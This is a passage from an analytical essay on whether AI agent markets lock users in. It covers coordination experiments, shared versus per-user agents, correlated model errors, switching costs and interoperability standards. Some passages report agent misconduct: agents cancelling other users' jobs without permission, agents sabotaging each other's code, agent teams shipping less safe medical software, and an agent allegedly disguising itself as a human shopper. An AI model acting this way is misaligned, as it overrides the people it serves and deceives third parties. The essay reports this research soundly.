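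Even so, people didn't get stuck on the worse platform. With the higher payoff, they changed platforms between rounds 27% of the time, compared with 4% in the original game. Heggedal and Helland say these failures were not QWERTY outcomes, because behaviour never settled down. They suggest that people tended to repeat whatever had paid well before, so they kept returning to the worse platform after an occasional windfall there.

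Other experiments also show that whether players coordinate on the better option depends on the conditions. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that markets reliably moved to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*, these markets had four or eight players, who converged on one platform even when the two were identical. But when the better platform was also the riskier choice, Heggedal and Helland report, its share in those experiments was around 50% to 60%. They add that groups often fail to reach the best outcome in other laboratory games, such as the stag hunt, in which hunters must all cooperate to catch a stag but each can catch a hare alone.

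Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, came closer to the problem of durable investment by making choices irreversible. They tested Farrell and Saloner's model, in which each adopter privately knows how much a new technology is worth to them. Participants followed others much as the model predicts, but they were more reluctant to go first. This makes a large first adopter more important than the model implies.

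### The same songs, different hits

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, came closest to rerunning history. They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Only some visitors could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

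The researchers ran several markets of the second kind side by side. All began with the same songs and no downloads, and visitors saw only the choices people had made in their own market. If quality alone decided success, the markets should have produced mostly the same hits.

Separate groups of listeners made different songs popular. Seeing other people's choices made the popular songs more popular and harder to predict. Both effects grew when the researchers made popularity information more influential. Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

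Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with participants who differed considerably in background, behaviour and taste. This is reassuring, but two of the three original researchers ran the second study, so it isn't an independent replication.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a more aggressive test with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the songs' popularity ranking. Most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with their false rank. But the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted ranking, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered.

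But nobody in these markets was locked in. Downloads by strangers don't make a song more useful, and visitors could download as many songs as they liked. Visitors used popularity as a clue to quality, or perhaps just as a guide to what to try first. The experiments therefore confirm Arthur's claim that early accidents can make a market unpredictable, but they don't test his claim that the market becomes hard to change.

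### Are people choosing agents more like the groups or the listeners?

The laboratory groups usually found the better platform, while listeners in the music markets often failed to agree on the better songs. Much of the difference probably comes from what people knew and how many of them there were. Hossain and Morgan's subjects could see the exact payoffs, and one person switching moved a quarter of the market. The music listeners chose among 48 unfamiliar songs with no objective measure of quality, and they had thousands of strangers to follow. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of options and whether people chose repeatedly.

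Most people choosing an AI agent are closer to the music listeners. There are millions of them, they don't know each other, and they can't look up how well each agent will serve them in five years. A deployment architecture is even harder to judge than a product. Someone can find out in an afternoon whether an agent books trains correctly, but may not learn who controls its memory until they try to leave.

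The comparison is imperfect. People use an agent every day and can discover that it is bad, whereas a visitor to the music site made a quick choice and left. Some buyers are also more like the laboratory groups. An employer choosing for 50,000 staff can run a trial, measure the results and move everyone together. Ten neighbours choosing a charging scheduler can talk to each other, which Hossain and Morgan's subjects couldn't. But these buyers face switching costs, which the laboratory subjects didn't.

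The music experiments suggest that a terrible agent is unlikely to win just because it was popular early. But if two arrangements are both decent, the choices of the first few million users could matter more than any difference in quality.

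## Experiments comparing one shared agent with an agent for each user

If one way of deploying agents worked far better than the others, early users might all choose it on its merits, and historical accident would matter little. In the closest thing to a direct test, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (*Worse Together*, 2026) gave groups of users either one shared agent or a separate agent for each user, and measured how well each group did.

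The single agent, called the coordinator, is a small version of central coordination. The agents in the teams resemble personally owned agents because each took instructions from only one user. But a company's fleet with one agent per customer would look much the same, so the experiment provides little evidence about who should own the agents.

### Four shared resources

Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios around four resources that were too scarce to satisfy everyone. They tested up to five models and usually ran each scenario at least 20 times per arrangement.

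In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing. One group of four has a budget of 100 million tokens but jobs that need 288 million, so somebody has to decide which jobs to drop. The researchers don't rank their jobs, but they mention deadlines and what will happen if the work is late. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%. Teams whose agents couldn't message each other achieved 7%.

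The second setting is a merge queue, where four programmers each want a fix added to shared software before a release, but the test machines can't check every fix in time. In the third, patients phone a fully booked clinic. An agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving a patient with a routine appointment, and it succeeds only if that patient gets a new appointment. In the fourth, a group shares a food order or a trip, and one person has a particular request. For example, Darius, who has coeliac disease, wants two cheap side dishes so that his colleagues can have proper meals within a $92 limit.

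The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. The last column shows how teams scored after the researchers changed their instructions or added a leader.

| | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team with messaging | Team after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Above the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8, but not 16 |
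| Merge queue | Share of the best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | 95.3%, 91.8% |
| Shared orders and trips | Runs that honoured the request | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% | 58%, 61% |

The clinic results depended heavily on whether the facts arrived together. When each urgent patient explained everything in one call, the teams came within about four points of the coordinator for three of the five models. Other scenarios spread the facts across calls. For example, a man calls to move his routine blood test, and an hour later his daughter, calling about her inhaler, mentions that he has started a drug that makes the test urgent. In these scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 93% as a coordinator and 57% as a team.

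### How the teams failed

In the computing task, most agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Large teams also used tokens on jobs that never finished, which was associated with lower scores.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. An AI judge decided what counted as permission, and the researchers didn't check its decisions against human judgment. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The budget couldn't cover every job, so cancelling one could benefit the group even though its owner would have good reason to be angry.

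In the shared orders, agents usually passed on what their users wanted, but often too late. They sent this information to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed team runs, but that agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. The clinic teams also failed to act on what they knew. When the facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams missed.

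### Repairing the teams

For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it could only give advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every group size. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value, the teams also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

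In the merge queue, the agents needed to know which fixes mattered most. Teams scored 97% when they had a lead, the release manager's priority list and a rule to drop the last fix on the list. Opus 5 agents did about as well with only the list. But adding a lead without guidance lowered the score in the hardest scenario from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. Several of the changes that raised scores were tested with only five runs per scenario, so their exact scores are uncertain.

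The clinic teams had no lead. Their agents received three extra instructions: don't send an urgent patient away with advice or a place on a waiting list, act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, and book the appointment before ending the call. These instructions raised joint success with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%.

Shared orders were harder to fix. House rules against changing other people's items helped, but the teams still did much worse than the coordinator. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. Changing the ordering software so that it blocked an order while the agent had unread messages worked better. When previously failed runs were repeated with this change, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the same cases were repeated without it.

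### Is the coordinator's advantage structural?

The coordinator has two structural advantages, in that it reads every request and nobody can undo its decisions halfway through. In the computing task, these seemed to matter more as groups grew, since even teams with a good lead didn't overtake the coordinator in groups of 16.

In the clinic and the merge queue, most of the gap seems to come from design. Although the clinic teams had 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller, they overtook the coordinator once they had better instructions. The programmers' agents needed a clear order of priority. Opus 5's clinic teams did better without direct messages (81.0% compared with 69.5%) because they could still leave notes on patients' records.

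The repaired teams' wins over the coordinator are less impressive than they look, because the coordinator never received the clinic instructions or the release manager's list and might have improved just as much with them. On the other hand, the researchers chose clinic scenarios that a lone Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle. That was a sensible way to isolate coordination problems, but it left out cases that would overwhelm a single agent.

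A company running a fleet could make these repairs overnight by adding three instructions to all its agents. People who own their agents would each have to agree, and a researcher whose jobs rank last has a reason to refuse. But whoever runs the shared resource could often set the rules instead. An ordering platform can reject orders from any agent with unread messages, whoever owns it. The ten neighbours could fit their charging line with a device that won't start charging a seventh car. Personally owned agents may therefore work well together without a central agent deciding everything, and changing such rules is much easier than replacing a coordinator that a whole group relies on.

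### Teams that share one goal

Teams can also fail when all their agents work for the same person. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. This setup is closer to a company organising its own agents than to giving each user an agent.

One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Catching 95% of cases meant treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test, at $4,000 each. Even if the software discharged the other 73 people, at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

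Teams of agents built less safe software than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software did. The gap was smaller for less capable models, and was five points or less for two of them. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't reliably predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

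Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole system less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the news results less well.

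Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most dependable repair was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Paliskara and colleagues' team leads filled a similar gap, because somebody had to look at the whole budget. (Anthropic's fellowship programme supported both studies, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.)

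### Separate agents that think alike

Ten neighbours could each own an agent, but if all the agents run on the same AI model, they might reason alike and make the same mistake at once. For example, if they learn from a notice that the charging line is usually quiet at midnight, they might all start charging then and trip the breaker.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found something similar in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They had 50 agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, choose between two identical roads each morning. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. When the agents received a tip naming the road that had been emptier the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes.

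The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers might see the tip and switch to that road. The average journey rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents crowded onto the other road, apparently because they expected everyone else to follow the tip. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 to 26 minutes by switching alone. Few did, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. The agents' different travel histories and slightly different attitudes to delay weren't enough to make them choose differently from one another.

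Groups of 20 people who saw the same warning had journeys averaging about 62 minutes. Some habitually followed the warning and others went against it, which probably helped to balance traffic between the roads. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If those agents had been driving for customers, the customers would have had shorter journeys by choosing their own roads.

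The size of this effect depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but their journeys took only 3 to 5 minutes longer. GPT-5.4 mini did much better when it could reason before choosing, averaging 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. Yet the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even without the warning. The instructions told every agent to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged the problem.

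A coordinator could fix it by sending 25 cars down each road. Separate agents designed to choose a road by coin toss would do almost as well, with an average journey of 60.8 minutes, less than a minute longer than with the coordinator.

The same researchers tested random numbers directly in another experiment, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). They gave each of nine agents one last chance to run a job. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed A as out of service, but the agents saw a record of a job that had just succeeded there.

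With four of the five models, all or nearly all of the agents sent their jobs to A. About six jobs finished, and B stood idle. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose B and finished fewer than five jobs on average. The researchers then gave each agent a different random number without explaining its purpose. Groups using Gemini or GPT-6.1 Sol finished 7.25 jobs on average, close to the maximum of eight. Giving all nine agents the same number didn't produce this improvement. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna hardly responded to different numbers. Crowding did no harm when there was enough slack, such as a second chance to run the job.

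### Would different models solve the problem?

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

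Some of this agreement may be harmless. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more than a simple calculation predicts just because some questions are hard for all of them. Still, forecasting experiments suggest the practical effect can be large. According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents using the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, while ten using different models would be equivalent to about 2.2.

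Similar behaviour can be useful when the agents are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a financial market and found that AI traders moved prices closer to an asset's true value when they had accurate information. When every trader saw the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times those in a market without AI traders.

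Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their software project. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in real use, which have different backgrounds and run on different models, but still much less than among people.

These problems are not unique to personal ownership. A fleet can also run on one model, and a coordinator's mistake affects the whole group even if no other agent would have made it. An owner who can replace the model has some protection, but only if the replacement makes different mistakes.

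### Would early users flock to a coordinator?

Groups that already have somebody in charge have the most reason to adopt a coordinator. A laboratory director, a clinic manager or the person responsible for a software release could choose one for everybody, and these experiments suggest that it would often work better than a team of agents used without modification. If a few large organisations did this, coordinators could gain an early lead.

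Individuals have weaker reasons to choose a shared agent. Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured results for the group, but a person choosing an agent will care about their own results. A shared agent that gets the most value from a limited budget may give some people nothing, and those people might prefer an agent that represents only them.

Crowding could also limit the popularity of any one model. On a congested road, an agent that makes the same choices as other people's agents becomes less useful as it spreads, the opposite of the increasing returns in Arthur's model. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) studied a game that agents win by choosing the less popular of two options. A leading model's advantage declined in a way consistent with its copies making the same choices. Crowding might encourage people to use different models, but it could equally lead a group to let one coordinator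 allocate road space.

The coordinator's scores also don't measure privacy. In Darius's scenario, it could read all four colleagues' notes about food and health, whereas each agent in the team could initially read only its own user's notes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 models could serve several people at once. Even leading models often failed to keep stable priorities when users disagreed, and they revealed more private information as conversations went on. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, had separate agents schedule meetings without seeing each other's calendars. They found that agents that withheld information to protect privacy could leave others without what they needed to share the inconvenience fairly.

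All these tasks were simulations, and most left room for compromise. Anthropic tested a harsher case by giving three agents incompatible instructions for rewriting the same program. The agents locked each other out and wrote software to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. If newer models keep getting better at resolving conflicts, part of the coordinator's advantage could disappear within a few years. But Srinivasan and colleagues found no such steady improvement in their teams.

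Paliskara and colleagues also did not have rival companies compete to supply the coordinator, or test what would happen if its operator favoured some users over others. In practice, much would depend on whether the group could stop or replace the coordinator. Their longest tasks covered a single simulated night, and no user could leave for another provider. Nobody has yet measured how much harder a coordinator becomes to replace once it has spent years learning a group's habits.

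## What keeps users and companies with one agent provider

There is some evidence about how easily people leave the AI products they use now, and much of it counts against lock-in.

### Changing the model is easy

Changing the AI model behind an agent costs very little. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, an essay from July 2026, point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make models that perform about equally well, and that customers can check this against hundreds of benchmarks. For a growing share of work, models that anyone can download are good enough. Routing services such as OpenRouter remove most of the remaining effort, because a company's software can send every request in one format and the company can pick a different model by changing a setting. (Both authors work at Princeton. Kapur is no relation of the Kapoor who co-wrote *Build Agent Advocates*, but Kapoor commented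 on a draft, so the two works aren't fully independent.)

When rivals sell nearly the same thing, each can win customers by charging slightly less. If two companies each spend £1 to run a model and charge £1.50, either could take the whole market by charging £1.45, until the other cut its price to £1.40. Narayanan and Kapur expect this competition to push prices down towards the cost of running the models.

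Prices have certainly fallen. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* estimates that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and a developer typically holds such a position for only a few months. (Customers' bills may still rise, because agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.)

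### What the market shares measure

Market shares have also moved a lot. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's compilation, uses estimates from the web-traffic company Similarweb of visits to seven chatbots' websites. Four of them appear here, with the October 2025 visits for Gemini worked out from its growth rate:

| | Share, February 2025 | Share, October 2025 | Share, October 2026 | Visits, October 2025 | Visits, October 2026 |
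|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 56.6% | 6.17 billion | 6.05 billion |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.6% | 14.0% | 24.7% | about 1.2 billion | 2.64 billion |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.4% | 2.3% | 11.7% | 0.20 billion | 1.25 billion |
| Perplexity | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.22 billion | 0.09 billion |

ChatGPT's share of visits fell by 16.5 points in a year, but its monthly visits fell by only 2%, or about 0.1 billion. Most of the change in share came from rivals' growth, with Gemini and Claude together gaining about 2.5 billion monthly visits. Some of that growth probably came from newcomers who started with a rival, and some from people who kept their first assistant and added a second, which is easy because the main assistants have free versions. Visit counts can't separate the two groups. Perplexity's 60% fall in visits is better evidence that people leave, though many of its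 users are on its app instead.

Market shares depend heavily on what is counted. Fortune (2026) reported Apptopia data showing that xAI's Grok had 15.2% of the chatbot app market early in 2026. On the web, Grok had 3.5% of visits that January. Web visits also leave out Gemini on Android phones, Copilot inside Microsoft's office software, businesses that reach a model through other companies' programs, and agents working for people who never open the agent's website. The figures therefore mostly describe chatbots, which are easier to leave than an agent that has handled someone's mail for a year.

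A deployment architecture could persist while the companies inside it changed places. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude has changed operator but still uses an agent from a company's fleet. The combined share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rose from 83.5% in February 2025 to 93% in October 2026. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, used a different measure and put OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026 in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026).

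### What accumulates around an agent

Narayanan and Kapur think AI companies need customers to find it harder to leave. They cite estimates that the industry will invest $4–8 trillion in infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that in five years at a 5% profit margin, it would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output. Selling interchangeable models at close to cost is unlikely to bring in that much. Business software companies, by contrast, have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave.

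The essay therefore predicts that AI companies will focus on products built on their models and borrow methods from business software. A company that uses an agent accumulates conversation histories, searchable collections of documents, custom skills, tests and automated workflows. These make the agent more useful, and a new provider would lack them. In *AI agents*, the French Autorité de la concurrence raises the same concern about individuals, warning that stored user histories make agents more personal but also make changing agents "costly and difficult". Its opinion is based on consultations and about 40 written contributions, and doesn't measure the cost of changing agents.

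Users also give an agent more access rights as it takes on more tasks. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026) notes that moving a meeting can require an agent to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply. Giving a new agent the same permissions lets another company handle private information, so a careful user has a reason to grant as few as possible and to stay with the agent that already has them.

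Contracts are a more familiar obstacle to switching. A customer might sign for several years, pay in advance or promise to spend a minimum amount. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that such terms will hold large companies for long, because experienced purchasing departments will insist on portability before they sign and competition regulators can easily read a contract. They think bundling is more powerful. If Copilot comes with the Microsoft software a firm already pays for, it seems free, and a separate agent has to compete with that.

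People's habits and attachments also make switching harder. Staff get used to directing one company's agents and may lose the skill of doing the work themselves. Some people become attached to a model's manner. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, users protested until the company brought it back. Narayanan and Kapur treat this as a new kind of lock-in, but those users wanted a particular model that their own provider had withdrawn, so a rival with a similar manner might have won them over. The episode also shows a weakness of fleets, because an owner who had downloaded the model could have kept using it.

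Finally, buyers often can't tell how good the work is. A firm can check whether an agent booked the right train, but it may never learn whether a different agent would have written a better strategy paper. People tend to choose lawyers and consultants by reputation for the same reason, and Narayanan and Kapur expect this to slow switching even where it takes almost no technical work.

### "Digital workers"

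Narayanan and Kapur foresee the strongest lock-in coming from agents sold as "digital workers", which do a job alongside a company's staff. They suggest that Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first major release of this kind. A digital worker that takes part in every team's work would gradually learn things nobody has written down, such as which client always pays late or why two departments stopped sharing a budget. Other people's work would come to depend on it. Unless it was designed so that its knowledge could be moved elsewhere, they argue, the company would in effect be unable to get rid of it.

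A firm with 200 employees can lose a tenth of them each year, along with their unwritten knowledge, and carry on. But those 20 people leave one at a time, and most will explain their work to a successor. Replacing a provider would remove the digital worker from every team on the same day, and the provider would have little reason to help with the handover.

So far this is a forecast. Claude Tag has been on sale for about six months, and Narayanan and Kapur don't report any company trying and failing to replace a digital worker. They also expect companies to resist digital workers more than any other AI product because the dependence is so easy to foresee. The most important records are often in systems such as Salesforce or SAP, which AI companies don't control. If open standards let any agent work with those systems, much of the advantage could pass to the customers.

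### Why network effects are still weak

Narayanan and Kapur find nothing in AI yet that matches the network effect Windows gained from the programs developers wrote for it. OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, was unsuccessful, and they consider Claude's range of plugins too limited to keep anyone from leaving. Two months after they wrote, OpenAI launched its dots, which have thousands of apps and plugins. These might change this, but a plugin that works with several companies' agents doesn't tie users to any one company.

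Learning could create a second network effect. If a provider trained its models on what its agents did for each customer, every new customer would improve the product for the others, as in Arthur's model. Businesses have mostly refused to let providers train on their data. But Narayanan and Kapur point out that a provider may need only one willing customer in each industry. A law firm that accepted a large discount in return for its records could help train an agent that every other law firm then wanted.

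### What a 200-person firm would have to rebuild

Suppose a surveying firm with 200 employees has used one provider's agents for two years and wants to switch providers. The numbers below are invented, but the categories come mainly from Narayanan and Kapur's essay.

| What the firm has | Could it export this? | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Yes, if it kept the originals | Let the new agent index them again |
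| 500 past cases for testing agents | Yes | Nothing |
| 40 skills | Yes, as text | Test and adjust them: 120 hours |
| 12 automated workflows | Partly; the steps but not the connections | Rebuild and check them: 240 hours |
| Memory of clients, projects and staff | Only what the provider lets it download | Explain things again, 2 hours per employee: 400 hours |
| Access rights to 15 systems | No | Set up and review new permissions: 60 hours |
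| Staff habits | No | Retrain, 6 hours per employee: 1,200 hours |
| Contract with 8 months left | No | Pay £48,000, or wait |

That comes to 2,020 hours, or £80,800 at £40 an hour, plus the cost of the contract. If the firm waited for the contract to run out and the new provider then saved it £5,000 a month, it would recover the £80,800 in about 16 months.

The firm could afford that but might still hesitate. The OECD says a developer's lead often lasts only a few months, so the new provider's advantage could disappear well before the 16 months were up. Rapid competition between models makes it harder for any company to dominate but also gives customers less reason to switch.

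Retraining accounts for more than half of the hours, much as it did for David's typists. Employees would need less of it if the new agent took instructions in ordinary English, as most do. Reducing retraining to one hour per employee would cut the total by about half. The firm could also move one team at a time and run both systems for a while. Agents could do much of the work of converting skills and workflows.

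Memory would still be difficult, even though it accounts for only a fifth of the hours here. The estimate assumes that the staff remember what the old agent knew. They mostly would after two years, but after ten, many of the people who could explain an old client's unusual terms would have left, and more hours of work would not recover that knowledge. The firm can avoid this by having its agents write what they learn into ordinary files in its own storage. Any agent can read such files, though they can't do everything a provider's own memory system can.

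### How companies tie agents to their other products

A household has fewer options than the surveying firm, because it has no purchasing department and can't negotiate its contract. It may also get an agent without choosing one. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products around the company's Gemini assistant, including Android phones, the Chrome browser, Gmail, Calendar, Maps, Photos, Google Pay and a shopping service. It also lists 18 around Microsoft's Copilot, from Windows to LinkedIn. Both counts include products that may do little to favour the company's agent.

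A company can tie users to its agent by installing it on their phones or placing it inside their email, and by giving it data or functions that outsiders don't get. If someone with an Android phone uses Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Pay, Gemini could plan a weekend away using all of them from the first day. A rival agent would need permission for each, and might still be unable to use features that Android reserves for Google's own services. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open some of these features to competitors.

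Shops can refuse an agent even when the customer has given it permission. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its shopping agent from making purchases, alleging that the agent had disguised itself as a person browsing.

Colville's article accompanies the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a report on how agents could concentrate economic and political power in a few companies. Colville predicts that a dominant company could charge shops high commissions, favour advertisers, and use what it knows about people to set the prices they pay. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard asks lawmakers to give AI agents the legal duties of loyalty that bind lawyers and estate agents, at least when the AI does similar work. These duties would reduce the danger of staying with one agent without making it easier to leave.

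### The dispute over market power

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says a fund connected with the Knight Foundation paid for Hubbard's fellowship. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) generally warns against regulating technology companies too early. It calls itself a non-profit research centre, which doesn't identify its funders.

ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, published in early 2026, argues that AI markets don't resemble earlier platform markets, because one person's chatbot doesn't get much better when others use it and investors keep funding new companies. Google and Meta also fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic despite having far more data and users. ICLE quotes the American judge Amit Mehta, who refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini inside Chrome because all of its competitors promote their own AI in the same way.

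ICLE's best example is Meta AI, which it reports had less than 1% of the market in January 2026 even though Meta had put the assistant inside WhatsApp, one of the world's most popular messaging services. If a tie that strong achieved so little, regulators may be worrying too much. But this figure seems to come from web traffic, which would miss most of the people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Momentic leaves Meta AI out of its ranking for that reason. Meta also changed its terms in October 2025 to keep rival general-purpose assistants off WhatsApp's business service, and the Italian competition authority ordered it to suspend the change. Meta would have had less reason to exclude rivals if it expected no benefit from the tie, although it said that supporting them would strain its systems.

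ICLE's evidence also predates the products that worry Colville. Most large AI companies released personal agents to the public only from mid-2026 onward. Gemini's share of web visits has fallen every month since June, which suggests that owning the phone platform and the email service doesn't guarantee success. But web visits are a poor measure of an agent that runs on a phone.

The OECD, which its member governments fund, takes a position between the two. It agrees with ICLE that companies compete hard over models, but it lists switching costs, default settings and bundling among the risks in the products people use. It expects the risks across AI markets to grow. It thinks security could add to them if customers came to prefer agents bundled with security protection from the same large company.

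ICLE and the Open Markets Institute could both be right, because newcomers can defeat the old platforms and then behave like them. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents might change which companies lead the platform economy while preserving its structure. OpenAI's success is good evidence that Google can't simply extend its dominance to AI, but much weaker evidence that people will end up controlling their own agents.

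Europe's order to Google may provide a better test. If rival agents gain many more users on European Android phones than on American ones over the next few years, Gemini's tie to Android was keeping users from switching. If rivals' shares stay similar in both markets, then either users preferred Gemini anyway or stored memory and habit matter more than access to the phone.

### Memory and access rights under David's three conditions

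David's conditions for lock-in were technical interrelatedness, increasing returns to adoption, and investment that is hard to reverse. Of the three, hard-to-reverse investment most helps whoever holds an agent's memory, because that memory takes years to build. Interrelatedness depends on the memory's format, since any agent can read plain notes, but a customised model works only with the provider that made it.

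Increasing returns are weak for an agent's memory of an individual user, because new sign-ups don't improve it. They are stronger inside an organisation. Each person who works with a shared agent teaches it something that helps their colleagues, so a team that switches to a different agent loses what everyone else has contributed. Providers could extend this effect to the whole market by training on their customers' records, but most businesses still refuse to allow this.

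Access rights are almost the opposite. They are easy to reverse, because a user can withdraw a permission in a minute. But interrelatedness is strong, because an agent can't shop or bank for a user unless it works with the systems of shops and banks. Increasing returns are also plausible, because a shop with a limited budget will connect first to the agents that most of its customers use, and those connections will attract more customers to the same agents.

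Memory alone could keep individual customers with their provider without giving one company the market, and access rights alone could favour a few large companies without tying individual users to any of them. The risk of lock-in is greater when one company controls both. If the maker of someone's phone also runs their agent, stores its memory and decides which other agents may use the phone's functions, a user who switched to a rival agent would lose years of memory and get a less capable agent.

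It is easiest for a household or firm to keep an agent's memory and permissions under its own control when it sets up its first agent. It has no memory to move and few permissions to reissue, so it has to do little more than ask the provider. Providers also have the most reason to agree then, because they are still competing for the customer.

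## Standards and rights of access: can agents from different makers work together

A household that controls its agent's memory and permissions still needs shops, banks and chargers to respond to that agent. Technical standards determine whether this is possible, but whether it happens also depends on law and business interests, because a shop whose systems work with every agent can still turn one away.

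### Tools, other agents and context

An agent can be open in one way and closed in another. It might connect to many companies' tools but block other makers' agents, or it might work with both but still prevent its user from moving what it has learned to a competitor.

The leading standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A company that wants agents to use its service runs a program called an MCP server. When an agent connects, the server sends it a list of actions, such as "find a charging slot", with a description of each in ordinary language. The AI model picks an action, the agent's software sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Connecting ten makes of agent to 50 services one pair at a time would take 500 separate connections. With a common protocol, 60 pieces of software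 are enough, one for each agent and each service.

Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents give each other work. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can send it a task and receive progress reports and a result, without either agent revealing its memory or tools. The ten neighbours' agents could use it to trade charging slots.

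No comparable standard covers everything a user might want to take to a new agent. AGENTS.md is a plain text file in which programmers tell coding agents how to work on a project, and Agent Skills is a format for folders of reusable instructions. Both cover what people write for their agents, but not what an agent learns about its user on its own.

| | Leading standard | Who governs it | Known use |
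|---|---|---|---|
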